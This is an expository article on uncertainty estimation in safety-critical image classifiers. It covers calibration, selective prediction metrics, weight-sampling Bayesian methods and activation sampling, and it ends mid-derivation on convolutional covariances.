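# Uncertainty estimation in safety-critical vision classifiers: sampling weights and sampling activations

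## What a classifier's uncertainty signal must do

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or empty road. Classifiers are now used in medical diagnosis and automated driving, where a wrong answer can hurt someone. None of them is right every time, so the people who rely on one need a number showing how far to trust each answer. Uncertainty estimation means producing that number and checking whether it is reliable.

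One large family of methods estimates uncertainty from the network's weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training. Many settings of the weights usually fit the training images about equally well, and if those settings disagree about a new image, the prediction may be wrong. A method can estimate this disagreement by randomly sampling either the weights or the layer outputs they produce, called activations, or it can compute the disagreement with a formula, without sampling. Comparing these methods requires criteria for a good uncertainty estimate.

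### From pixels to a probability

The last layer of a classifier puts out one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A skin-lesion classifier with three classes might output logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. People usually call the largest value, 0.94, the network's "confidence".

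This arithmetic doesn't tie 0.94 to how often the network is right. Softmax only compares the logits with one another, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also sum to 1 when the picture shows something outside the three classes, such as a coffee cup. A network that already classifies all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by scaling up its logits, which raises its confidence without changing any of its answers.

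The resulting error can be too much confidence or too little. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the accurate networks of the day were systematically overconfident, and a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes overconfidence as the usual fault. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in newer models on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of web photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but was underconfident, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but had a gap of only 0.038. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images (breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays), where the convolutional networks, old and new, were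 better calibrated than the transformers. A clinic therefore can't rely on a general correction, such as lowering every confidence by a few points, without measuring its own model on its own images.

### Averaging over plausible networks

Bayesian methods go after a different weakness: the top probability comes from one network, although the data would have supported many. Write D for the training data and w for the weights. The posterior, p(w|D), is the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. Bayes' rule builds it from two factors, how well a setting of the weights explains the training labels and how plausible that setting was beforehand: p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w). The posterior predictive is the set of class probabilities that comes from averaging the network's output over the posterior:

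p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here x is the new image and y is its class. The prediction is the average of every possible network's softmax output for the image, weighted by how plausible the data make each network.

Nobody can do this exactly for a deep network. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, lay out the two approximations that stand in for it. A simpler distribution q(w) replaces the posterior, and an average over M networks drawn from q replaces the integral:

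p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y|x,w_m)

Averaging over M sampled networks takes M runs for every image. The mean network, a single network with every weight set to its posterior mean, takes only one run but doesn't show how much the sampled networks disagree. Suppose three sampled networks give probabilities of malignancy of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.54, which average 0.81. The mean network would give one figure, perhaps 0.93, with no sign that a plausible network gave a probability close to 0.5.

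### Two reasons to be unsure

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image or the label. If a photograph doesn't show whether a lesion is malignant, more photographs of the same kind won't resolve the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited training data, as when the training set contains very few examples of a rare lesion type, and more data could reduce it.

The usual way to pull the two apart uses entropy, H[p] = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c. For two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard decomposition for M sampled networks:

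- total = H[(1/M) Σ_m p(y|x,w_m)], the entropy of the averaged prediction
- aleatoric = (1/M) Σ_m H[p(y|x,w_m)], the average entropy of the sampled predictions
- epistemic = total − aleatoric

The difference equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. Three invented images, each run through two sampled networks, illustrate the decomposition.

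| Image | Network 1: p(malignant) | Network 2: p(malignant) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every row, so a doctor should look at all three images today. The next step for image A is a better picture or a biopsy, while for image B it is to collect more training images like it. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about choosing which images to label next: selecting by total entropy spends the labeling budget on cases that more labels won't resolve.

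The scheme works less well on image C. The two networks pick opposite classes, but the epistemic term is nearly zero because each network assigns its pick only slightly more probability than the alternative. One proposed fix averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) over all pairs of sampled networks. Image C still scores only about 0.06 bits, and the measure can become extremely large when one network gives a class almost no probability.

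Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. We would expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest when the learner knows nothing and considers every probability of malignancy between 0 and 1 equally plausible, but the formula gives only about 0.28 bits in this case. It gives the full 1 bit to a learner that has narrowed the options to two, "certainly benign" and "certainly malignant", and therefore knows a fair amount. The aleatoric term is also unreliable because it averages over the learner's current beliefs. While those beliefs are wrong, the estimate of the image's ambiguity is wrong by an unknown amount.

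Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the inputs. Adding a second camera angle, for example, can remove some of the ambiguity that was labeled irreducible. The estimates can also be unreliable. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing epistemic estimators fell to near-random performance once the data contained real ambiguity. The decomposition is therefore a useful hint about why a model is unsure, but a weak basis for a safety argument.

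### Does 0.9 mean nine times out of ten?

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies Pr(answer correct | confidence = t) = t at every level t.

Imagine a skin-cancer screening service that has run its classifier on 1,000 images with known diagnoses; all its figures here are invented. The classifier gave 100 of the images a confidence of 0.9, and it was right on 80 of them. Confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.80, and the gap is 0.10, on the side of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages such gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

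ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The bin of 100 images adds (100/1,000) × 0.10 = 0.01 to the service's ECE.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common calibration measure, but it can miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose 50 images have confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.95, and another 50 have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85. In separate bins, each group shows a gap of 0.10. In a single bin, both averages are 0.90 and the ECE is zero. A similar effect appears in *UniJev* (2026), where one model that answers questions about images and text had an accuracy of 0.792 and a mean confidence of 0.753, which looks like mild underconfidence. On image questions, about half of its predictions had confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of those were right. On text, the few predictions above 0.95 were right only 70% of the time. A user who relied on the averages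 would have trusted the model too little on images and too much on text.

The definition also assumes that each image has one correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard calibration methods make the same assumption. If three dermatologists would split two to one on an image, a confidence of 0.67 reflects their disagreement fairly well, but the usual calculation scores it against the single recorded label.

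Two other scores need no bins, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p(true class). The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, Σ_c (p_c − y_c)², where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For example, if the service's 100 images come from a two-class problem, reporting 0.9 for all of them gives an NLL of 0.545 and a Brier score of 0.34, while reporting 0.8, the actual hit rate, gives 0.500 and 0.32.

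### Answering some images and referring the rest

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. In a screening service, a dermatologist takes the remaining cases. C. K. Chow worked out the option to abstain in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. A selective classifier consists of a classifier h, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. It outputs h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and a referral otherwise. The score need not be a probability, so predictive entropy or any other uncertainty measure will work, with its sign flipped if high values mean the model is unsure.

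Coverage is the share of images the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. Suppose the service sets its threshold so that the model answers 600 of the 1,000 images and gets 3 of them wrong. Coverage is then 60%, and selective risk is 3/600, or 0.5%. Suppose the next images in order of confidence are the 100 that scored 0.9. Lowering the threshold to include them would add 20 errors, bringing coverage to 70% and selective risk to 23/700, or about 3.3%. If the model answered all 1,000 images and made 100 errors, selective risk would be 10%.

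*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) frames the task as capping the risk and then maximizing coverage. Coverage at a given risk is the largest share of inputs the model can answer while keeping its error rate on them within the limit. For the invented service, coverage at 0.5% risk is 60%. That figure rests on only three errors, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk is wide, from about 0.1% to about 1.5%. The measure also counts all errors equally, although a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy cause different harm.

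Researchers judge a score across all thresholds by plotting risk against coverage and taking the area under the curve (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the mean of the selective risks over evenly spaced coverage levels. A lower value is better. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, a score that ranked every error last would reach an AURC of about 0.005, and a random ranking would average 0.10.

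*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts far too much weight on the most confident mistakes. In a list of 1,000 images ranked by confidence, an error at the top counts against the model at every coverage level, including those at which it has answered only a handful of images. That error adds roughly eleven times as much to AURC as an error at position 500. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all the images, answered or not (3/1,000 in the example, where selective risk is 3/600), so the top error weighs only twice as much as the one in the middle. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets tested. Comparisons between methods still mostly rely on AURC, but a small difference in it is weak evidence that one method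 is better.

### Calibrated and useless

A second model could give the same diagnoses as the service's model but report a confidence of 0.90 for every image. It would be right on 900 of the 1,000, so its calibration would be perfect and its ECE zero. But its confidence would not help decide which images the dermatologist should see, because no threshold could separate them. If the service chose 600 images to answer at random, it should expect 60 errors among them, compared with 3 under the original model.

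Calibration measures whether confidence values match accuracy on average, but referral depends on whether wrong answers get lower values than right ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that any correction that changes confidence values but preserves their order keeps the same images above the threshold at each level of coverage, so the risk there doesn't change. In one of Wieczorek and colleagues' measurements, a model judged whether a sentence about a pair of photographs was true. Temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number) cut ECE from 5.92% to 1.21%, but AURC and coverage at 0.5% and 1% risk did not change.

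NLL and the Brier score depend on both ranking and calibration, so an improvement in either score may come from better ranking or better calibration. Only better ranking helps to choose which cases to refer. Traub and colleagues therefore reject both scores as measures of selective prediction.

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real selective classifier with an ideal one that answers all the cases it gets right before any it gets wrong. They attribute the shortfall to several causes: labels that the image doesn't determine, a classifier too weak for the task, poor ranking, small evaluation samples, and imperfect training or a change in the images. A better uncertainty score directly improves only the ranking. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, which is some encouragement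 for methods that average over many networks.

Calibration is relevant to referral. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a clinical model across 25 conditions and found that the worse its calibration was on patients who had the condition, the less it gained from rejecting its low-confidence cases. For some conditions, rejection made performance worse. This is a correlation, but it has an obvious possible explanation. If a model is overconfident on sick patients and about right on healthy ones, a single confidence threshold will miss some sick patients who should be referred. Because few patients are sick, the overall ECE can still be low.

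## Sampling the weights

In weight sampling, the program fits the approximate posterior q(w) once. For each new image, it then draws M full sets of weights from q and averages the predictions of the M resulting networks.

A classifier with a single weight, w, illustrates the steps. Suppose the logit for "malignant" is w·x, where x is one feature of the image, and the logit for "benign" is always zero. Suppose q gives w a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and three draws are 1, 2 and 3. For an image with x = 1, the three networks give probabilities of malignancy of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which average 0.85. For an image with x = 0.2, they give 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. These probabilities vary less between networks, but they are all closer to 0.5, so each network's prediction is less certain.

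The averaged probability is an estimate, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of M, the number of draws. If the sampled probabilities for an image have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 30 draws is typically off by about 0.04, and halving that error takes 120 draws. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain q, and so in what they train and store.

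### Learning a mean and a spread for every weight

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is the diagonal Gaussian posterior (also called "mean-field"), which gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and ignores correlations between weights. The search minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. Nobody can compute that directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but Bayes' rule turns it into

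KL[q(w) ‖ p(w|D)] = log p(D) − ( E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] )

Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, making the bracket as large as possible brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows. The bracket is the variational objective. Its expected log-likelihood is high when networks drawn from q explain the training labels well, and its KL term is a charge for moving q away from the prior p(w). For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the charge for one weight is

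ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

With s = 1, a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1.93 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A weight left at the prior incurs no penalty, which causes problems.

Training needs the gradient of an average over random weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, obtained it with a method they called Bayes by Backprop. At each step, the program draws ε from a standard normal distribution, one number per weight, and sets

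w = μ + σε

The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the trained parameters. Ordinary backpropagation through the sampled network therefore gives the data term's gradient with respect to μ, and multiplying that gradient by ε gives the gradient with respect to σ. To keep σ positive, the program trains ρ and computes σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). When training runs in batches, each batch's loss includes only a fraction of the KL term, so that the fractions add up to the full term over one pass through the data.

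The method stores two numbers per weight instead of the usual one. In Blundell and colleagues' tests, each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units. More draws per step give steadier gradients, but Nazarovs, Mehta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Graph Reparameterizations for Enabling 1000+ Monte Carlo Iterations* that running the draws one after another needs the memory of a single pass but takes time in proportion to their number, while holding them all at once soon fills the graphics card's memory. Their solution applies only to the KL term, which has the short formula above for Gaussians but needs sampling for many other distributions.

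The early results were modest. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Blundell and colleagues' network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with plain training. It needed a prior that mixed a broad and a narrow Gaussian to reach that error. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, the error was 2.04%, worse than plain training. The MNIST experiments compared error rates but did not check calibration. Variational training was also hard to apply to deep residual networks, a problem that later optimizers such as IVON address.

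### Reading the spread from the curvature

The Laplace approximation starts with a network that somebody has already trained. Ideally, training ended at weights w* where the loss L(w) is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so close to w* the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux*, exp(−L) is proportional to the posterior if L is the usual classification loss summed over the training set plus weight decay (a penalty on large weights, equivalent to a Gaussian prior). Replacing L with the quadratic therefore gives a Gaussian posterior with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the smaller the variance. With a prior variance of 1, a direction in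 which the training data contribute a curvature of 99 has a variance of 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. A direction that has no effect on the training loss keeps the prior's variance of 1.

The full Hessian is far too big. For a network with 25 million weights it has 625 trillion entries. It can also contain negative curvature, which would mean a negative variance, so most implementations replace it with a related matrix that can't (the Fisher information or generalized Gauss–Newton matrix). That matrix is just as large and needs simplifying in turn:

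- Keeping only the diagonal costs one extra number per weight and gives a diagonal Gaussian posterior again.
- Kronecker factorization treats each layer separately and writes its part of the matrix as a product of two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2 million numbers stand in for a trillion.
- Low-rank versions keep only the most important directions.

Another option is to treat only some of the weights as uncertain, often just those of the last layer.

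Drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the network with them can give poor predictions. Daxberger and colleagues cite an explanation by Immer and colleagues that the simplified curvature matrix doesn't match the network that makes the predictions. It often works better to predict with a linear approximation of the network around w*. The logits for an image then follow a Gaussian with the trained network's logits as mean and J H⁻¹ Jᵀ as covariance, where J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. This takes one forward pass plus the derivatives, and any sampling is over a handful of logits instead of the weights.

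The Laplace approximation is convenient because it leaves the trained network's weights unchanged. Daxberger and colleagues argued that researchers had wrongly dismissed the method as computationally demanding and inferior, and they released software for it. Newer tools include *laplax* (2025), a package for the JAX programming framework.

### Following the optimizer

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a different batch of images, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) used this movement as a rough approximation of the posterior. Their method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), continues training at a fairly high constant learning rate and records the weights at intervals.

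The average of the recorded weights, w̄, becomes the mean of the Gaussian. A running average of their squares gives each weight a variance, collected in the diagonal matrix Σ_diag. The program also keeps the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D, which shows how the weights moved together. The covariance is ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K−1)), with the factor ½ because both terms already include each weight's own variance. A draw is cheap:

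w = w̄ + Σ_diag^½ z₁/√2 + D z₂/√(2(K−1))

Here z₁ is a standard normal number for every weight, and z₂ is just K such numbers.

Maddox and colleagues trained downloaded ImageNet networks for ten more epochs (passes over the training set), recording the weights four times per epoch. They used 30 draws of the weights for prediction. Many vision networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages collected from the training images. Each draw needs its own averages, so they ran a tenth of the ImageNet training images through every sampled network. A clinic could avoid repeating this for each patient by preparing the 30 networks in advance, but it would have to store all of them.

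SWAG did well for its time. On CIFAR-100 with a 164-layer residual network, one SWAG run reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.660. This was better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks (0.692) but worse than an ensemble of five (0.648), which took five times as much training as SWAG. Averaging the recorded weights and applying temperature scaling was often nearly as good as SWAG, as long as the test images resembled the training images.

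The optimizer's path covers very few of the millions of possible directions, so Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction. When they used the diagonal term alone, they found almost no variance along the main directions in which the weights had moved, so the matrix D is needed to capture that variance. SWAG is still used outside vision. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) includes it among its uncertainty methods for models of the forces between atoms.

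### Training several networks

Deep ensembles don't use a formula for q. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained M copies of the same network and averaged their probabilities. They recommended M = 5. Each copy started from different random weights and trained on the full dataset, with the images in a different order. Training each copy on its own random resample instead, as older ensemble methods do, gave worse results, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

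Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each network's prediction to the average prediction. Divided by M, that sum equals the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition, so an ensemble's output fits the same framework as any other set of sampled weights. They nevertheless called the method non-Bayesian because no step in it is designed to approximate the posterior. A practical difference is that an ensemble has only M networks, and adding another requires another training run.

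Their ImageNet results with an Inception network show that the benefit of adding networks shrinks quickly. One network had an error of 22.2% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.959. Five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten reduced them only slightly further, to 18.7% and 0.789.

Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, get more networks from the same storage by sampling each layer separately. If each of N layers has K stored versions, these can form K^N networks, so five versions of each layer in a three-layer network give 125 combinations. The layers are trained in random combinations from the start. Mixing layers from different members of an ordinary deep ensemble wouldn't work, because those layers were never trained together.

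Combinations that begin with the same layers can also share work. Running all 125 networks separately takes 375 layer computations, while computing each shared beginning only once reduces the total to 155 (5 + 25 + 125). On a four-layer network for MNIST, sharing made prediction up to 19 times faster. With five versions per layer, quality peaked at 36 selected networks rather than when every combination was used. A selection of 20 was still twice as good as a deep ensemble of 30 separate networks, which took six times the memory. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis measured quality only on synthetic regression problems, where a mathematical model supplied the reference answer, so the gains in quality may not carry over to photographs.

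In the table, P is the number of weights in one ordinary network.

| Method | What is trained | Numbers stored | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Gaussian variational inference | μ and σ for every weight, together | 2P | M passes |
| Laplace approximation | One ordinary network, then a curvature estimate from the training data | 2P with a diagonal; more with Kronecker factors | M passes, or one pass plus derivatives |
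| SWAG | One ordinary network plus extra epochs | (K + 2)P | M passes, after renewing batch-normalization averages for each draw |
| Deep ensemble | M ordinary networks | MP | M passes |
| Layer ensemble | K versions of every layer, together | KP | One pass per chosen combination, less the shared layers |

### One draw for the whole batch

Graphics cards process images in batches, and normally all the images in a batch share one draw of the weights. A linear layer can then process the whole batch by multiplying two large matrices, the batch and the weights. If each of 128 images had its own draw, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need 128 million weights in memory instead of 1 million, and the large multiplication would become 128 small ones. But sharing a draw makes the gradient noisier during training, because one unusual draw affects every example in the batch.

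Sharing a draw across a batch also preserves correlations between predictions, because the same network classifies every image. Suppose a batch contains two similar lesions, and one sampled network gives each a 0.88 probability of malignancy while another gives each 0.12. Each lesion averages 0.5, and the probability that both are malignant is the average of 0.88² and 0.12², or 0.39. If every image got its own draw, the correlation would disappear and the figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Estimating how many melanomas a day's screening might miss requires shared draws, because a network that is wrong about one lesion is probably wrong about the similar one too. For a single image, the long-run average is the same either way.

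Within an image, sharing a sampled filter across positions affects the uncertainty of even a single prediction. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over all positions. For example, a uniform patch of skin might cover 100 positions, and uncertainty in the weights might give the filter's response a standard deviation of 1. A later layer then averages the responses. If all positions use the same sampled filter, they are all off by the same amount, and the average still has a standard deviation of 1. If each position uses a separately sampled filter, the errors largely cancel and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The network would look ten times more certain, although the training data had provided no more information about the filter.

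### Where the diagonal Gaussian fails

Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, partly because of the direction of the divergence it minimizes. The objective penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and only lightly for missing places where the posterior has some. When weights are correlated, a diagonal Gaussian can avoid the heavy penalty only by shrinking. Take two weights whose true posterior is Gaussian, with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.95. The best diagonal approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. (A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian makes the same error.)

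Another fault is that the network may stop using most of its units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to predict house prices in Boston. In 39 of the units, the distribution of the outgoing weight was concentrated at zero and the distributions of all the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

The KL term explains why setting a unit's outgoing weight to zero can raise the objective. Each unit in that network had 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If all 14 have μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 under a prior of standard deviation 1, the unit adds 27 nats to the KL term. Once the outgoing weight is fixed at zero, the incoming weights no longer affect the output and can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. The outgoing weight, at μ = 0 and σ = 0.01, then adds about 4 nats. The KL term falls by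 23 nats, so the objective rises unless the unit was improving the fit by more than that. As a result, where little data is available, the approximate posterior over the outgoing weights is concentrated near zero when it should be wide.

Trippe and Turner ruled out bad luck in the optimization by generating data from a known network and starting the training at the true weights. Units still switched off, though fewer did with more data. They also found that fixed variances, which can't switch off units this way, gave better predictions than learned ones on four of six small regression datasets, mostly by narrow margins. A more flexible Gaussian with correlations inside each layer did worse than the diagonal one on five of the six, but it had to train with noisier gradients, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

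Blundell and colleagues had earlier removed 95% of the weights from one of their digit-classification networks, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. They presented this as a way to get small, fast networks, but Trippe and Turner read it as a symptom of overpruning. The evidence is ambiguous, because ordinary networks also tolerate heavy pruning. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) gives firmer support for Trippe and Turner's reading by proving that the KL term pulls the output weights toward zero as the number of hidden units grows without limit. This is a problem for modern vision models, because much of their accuracy comes from their size.

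The most worrying failure for safety is overconfidence on inputs that lie between groups of training data. A driving dataset might contain many scenes in full daylight and many at night but none at dusk, and a classifier should be less sure at dusk. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that diagonal Gaussian inference did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail badly on versions with a gap in the middle of the training data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks using this method were often more confident between two clusters of data than at the clusters.

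That work also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and under some important conditions, the variance of the output at a point between two others can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 in the gap, however wide the gap is. This problem comes from the approximation rather than the Bayesian average. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) points out that it disappears with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that follows the posterior closely on small networks.

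Researchers disagree about whether adding layers solves the problem. The 2019 paper proved that sufficiently wide networks with more layers can represent any pattern of uncertainty, including high uncertainty in the gap. The networks it trained still fell short of this, and it argued that the limit probably extends in practice to deeper networks and to classification. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) used the same theorem to support the case for depth and showed that uncertainty in the gap grows as layers are added. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats that case but concedes that the uncertainty can still be too low. A network with three layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty between the clusters, but less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, and achieving this involved tuning the balance between the prior and the data. Both sides relied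 on small synthetic regression problems, so a diagonal Gaussian classifier trained without images taken at dusk still needs to be tested on them.

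## Sampling the layer activations

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The weights affect the rest of the network only through these sums, called pre-activations. Instead of sampling the weights, a program can therefore work out the distribution they imply for each sum and sample from that. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,000 random numbers per image instead of a million.

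*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) proposed activation sampling to reduce the computation needed for variational training and the noise in its gradients. Activation sampling gives exactly the same uncertainty as weight sampling in some layers, but the usual version does not in the convolutional and transformer layers that make up most vision models.

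### The distribution of a sum

Write a_1, …, a_n for the inputs to a layer when the network processes one image. Pre-activation j is b_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij. Under a diagonal Gaussian posterior, weight w_ij has mean μ_ij and variance σ²_ij, independently of the others. Multiplying it by the fixed number a_i gives a Gaussian with mean a_i μ_ij and variance a_i² σ²_ij. A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, and both the means and the variances add up:

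γ_j = Σ_i a_i μ_ij

δ_j = Σ_i a_i² σ²_ij

The program draws one standard normal number ζ_j per output and sets

b_j = γ_j + √δ_j ζ_j

Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.25, and weight variances 0.04 and 0.01. Its activation has mean 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0 and variance 1 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.08. Weight sampling draws the weights 0.5 + 0.2ε₁ and −0.25 + 0.1ε₂, which give an activation of 0.2ε₁ + 0.2ε₂. This has the same mean and variance but takes two random numbers instead of one. The second weight has a quarter of the first one's variance but contributes equally to the activation's variance because its input is twice as large.

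For a whole batch, the program needs two matrix multiplications, one of the inputs with the means and one of the squared inputs with the variances. It then adds the noise, applies the nonlinearity and passes the result to the next layer. *Training Bayesian Neural Networks with Sparse Subspace Variational Inference* (2024) uses this procedure for networks in which most weights are zero. *BALI* (2024) presents a method that infers the weights layer by layer and can use either kind of sampling, and it notes that sampling the outputs reduces the noise. Wieczorek and colleagues instead use formulas to carry means and variances through the network without sampling.

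### Where the two kinds of sampling agree

Activation sampling is exact in a fully connected network that uses each weight once per image, provided we consider one image at a time. Each pre-activation in a layer has its own set of weights, so the pre-activations are independent given the layer's inputs. Once the program has drawn the first layer's values, they are fixed inputs to the second layer. The second layer's weights are independent of them, so the same formula applies.

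The final output is a draw from the same distribution that weight sampling would give. The nonlinearities usually make that distribution non-Gaussian, but the method doesn't require a Gaussian. Repeating the pass M times with new noise gives the same posterior predictive and the same split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, apart from sampling error. Many vision models end in a fully connected layer that takes one feature vector per image. If only that layer's weights are uncertain, activation sampling is exact for the whole model.

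The diagonal posterior mainly saves computation. With correlated Gaussian weights, the sums would still be Gaussian, but computing δ_j would require all the covariances between weights. If weights belonging to different outputs were correlated, the program would also have to draw those outputs jointly.

Activation sampling normally draws new noise for every image, which makes the covariance between two images' pre-activations zero. If one sampled network processes both images, with inputs a and a′, that covariance is Σ_i a_i a′_i σ²_ij. The variational objective doesn't depend on these covariances because it sums one expected log-likelihood per image, so training still optimizes the right quantity. Estimates that combine several images, such as the day's count of missed melanomas, still need shared draws of the weights. A draw of activations also applies to only one image, so there is no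 sampled network to store and reuse.

### One weight matrix, many positions

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. At the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, patches of 16 × 16 pixels give 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each linear layer inside a transformer block applies the same weight matrix to every token, as a convolution applies the same filter at every position. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) state in *Flipout* that the exact trick applies only to fully connected networks without weight sharing.

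*Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) samples the activations of a convolutional layer. It convolves the input with the filter means, convolves the squared input with the filter variances, and adds noise to the first result, scaled by the square root of the second. This gives the right mean and variance at every position, but if the program draws separate noise for each position, the correlations between positions will be wrong.

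For positions t and t′ with inputs a_ti and a_t′i, the shared weights give

Cov(b_tj, b_t′j) = Σ_i a_ti a_t′i σ²_ij

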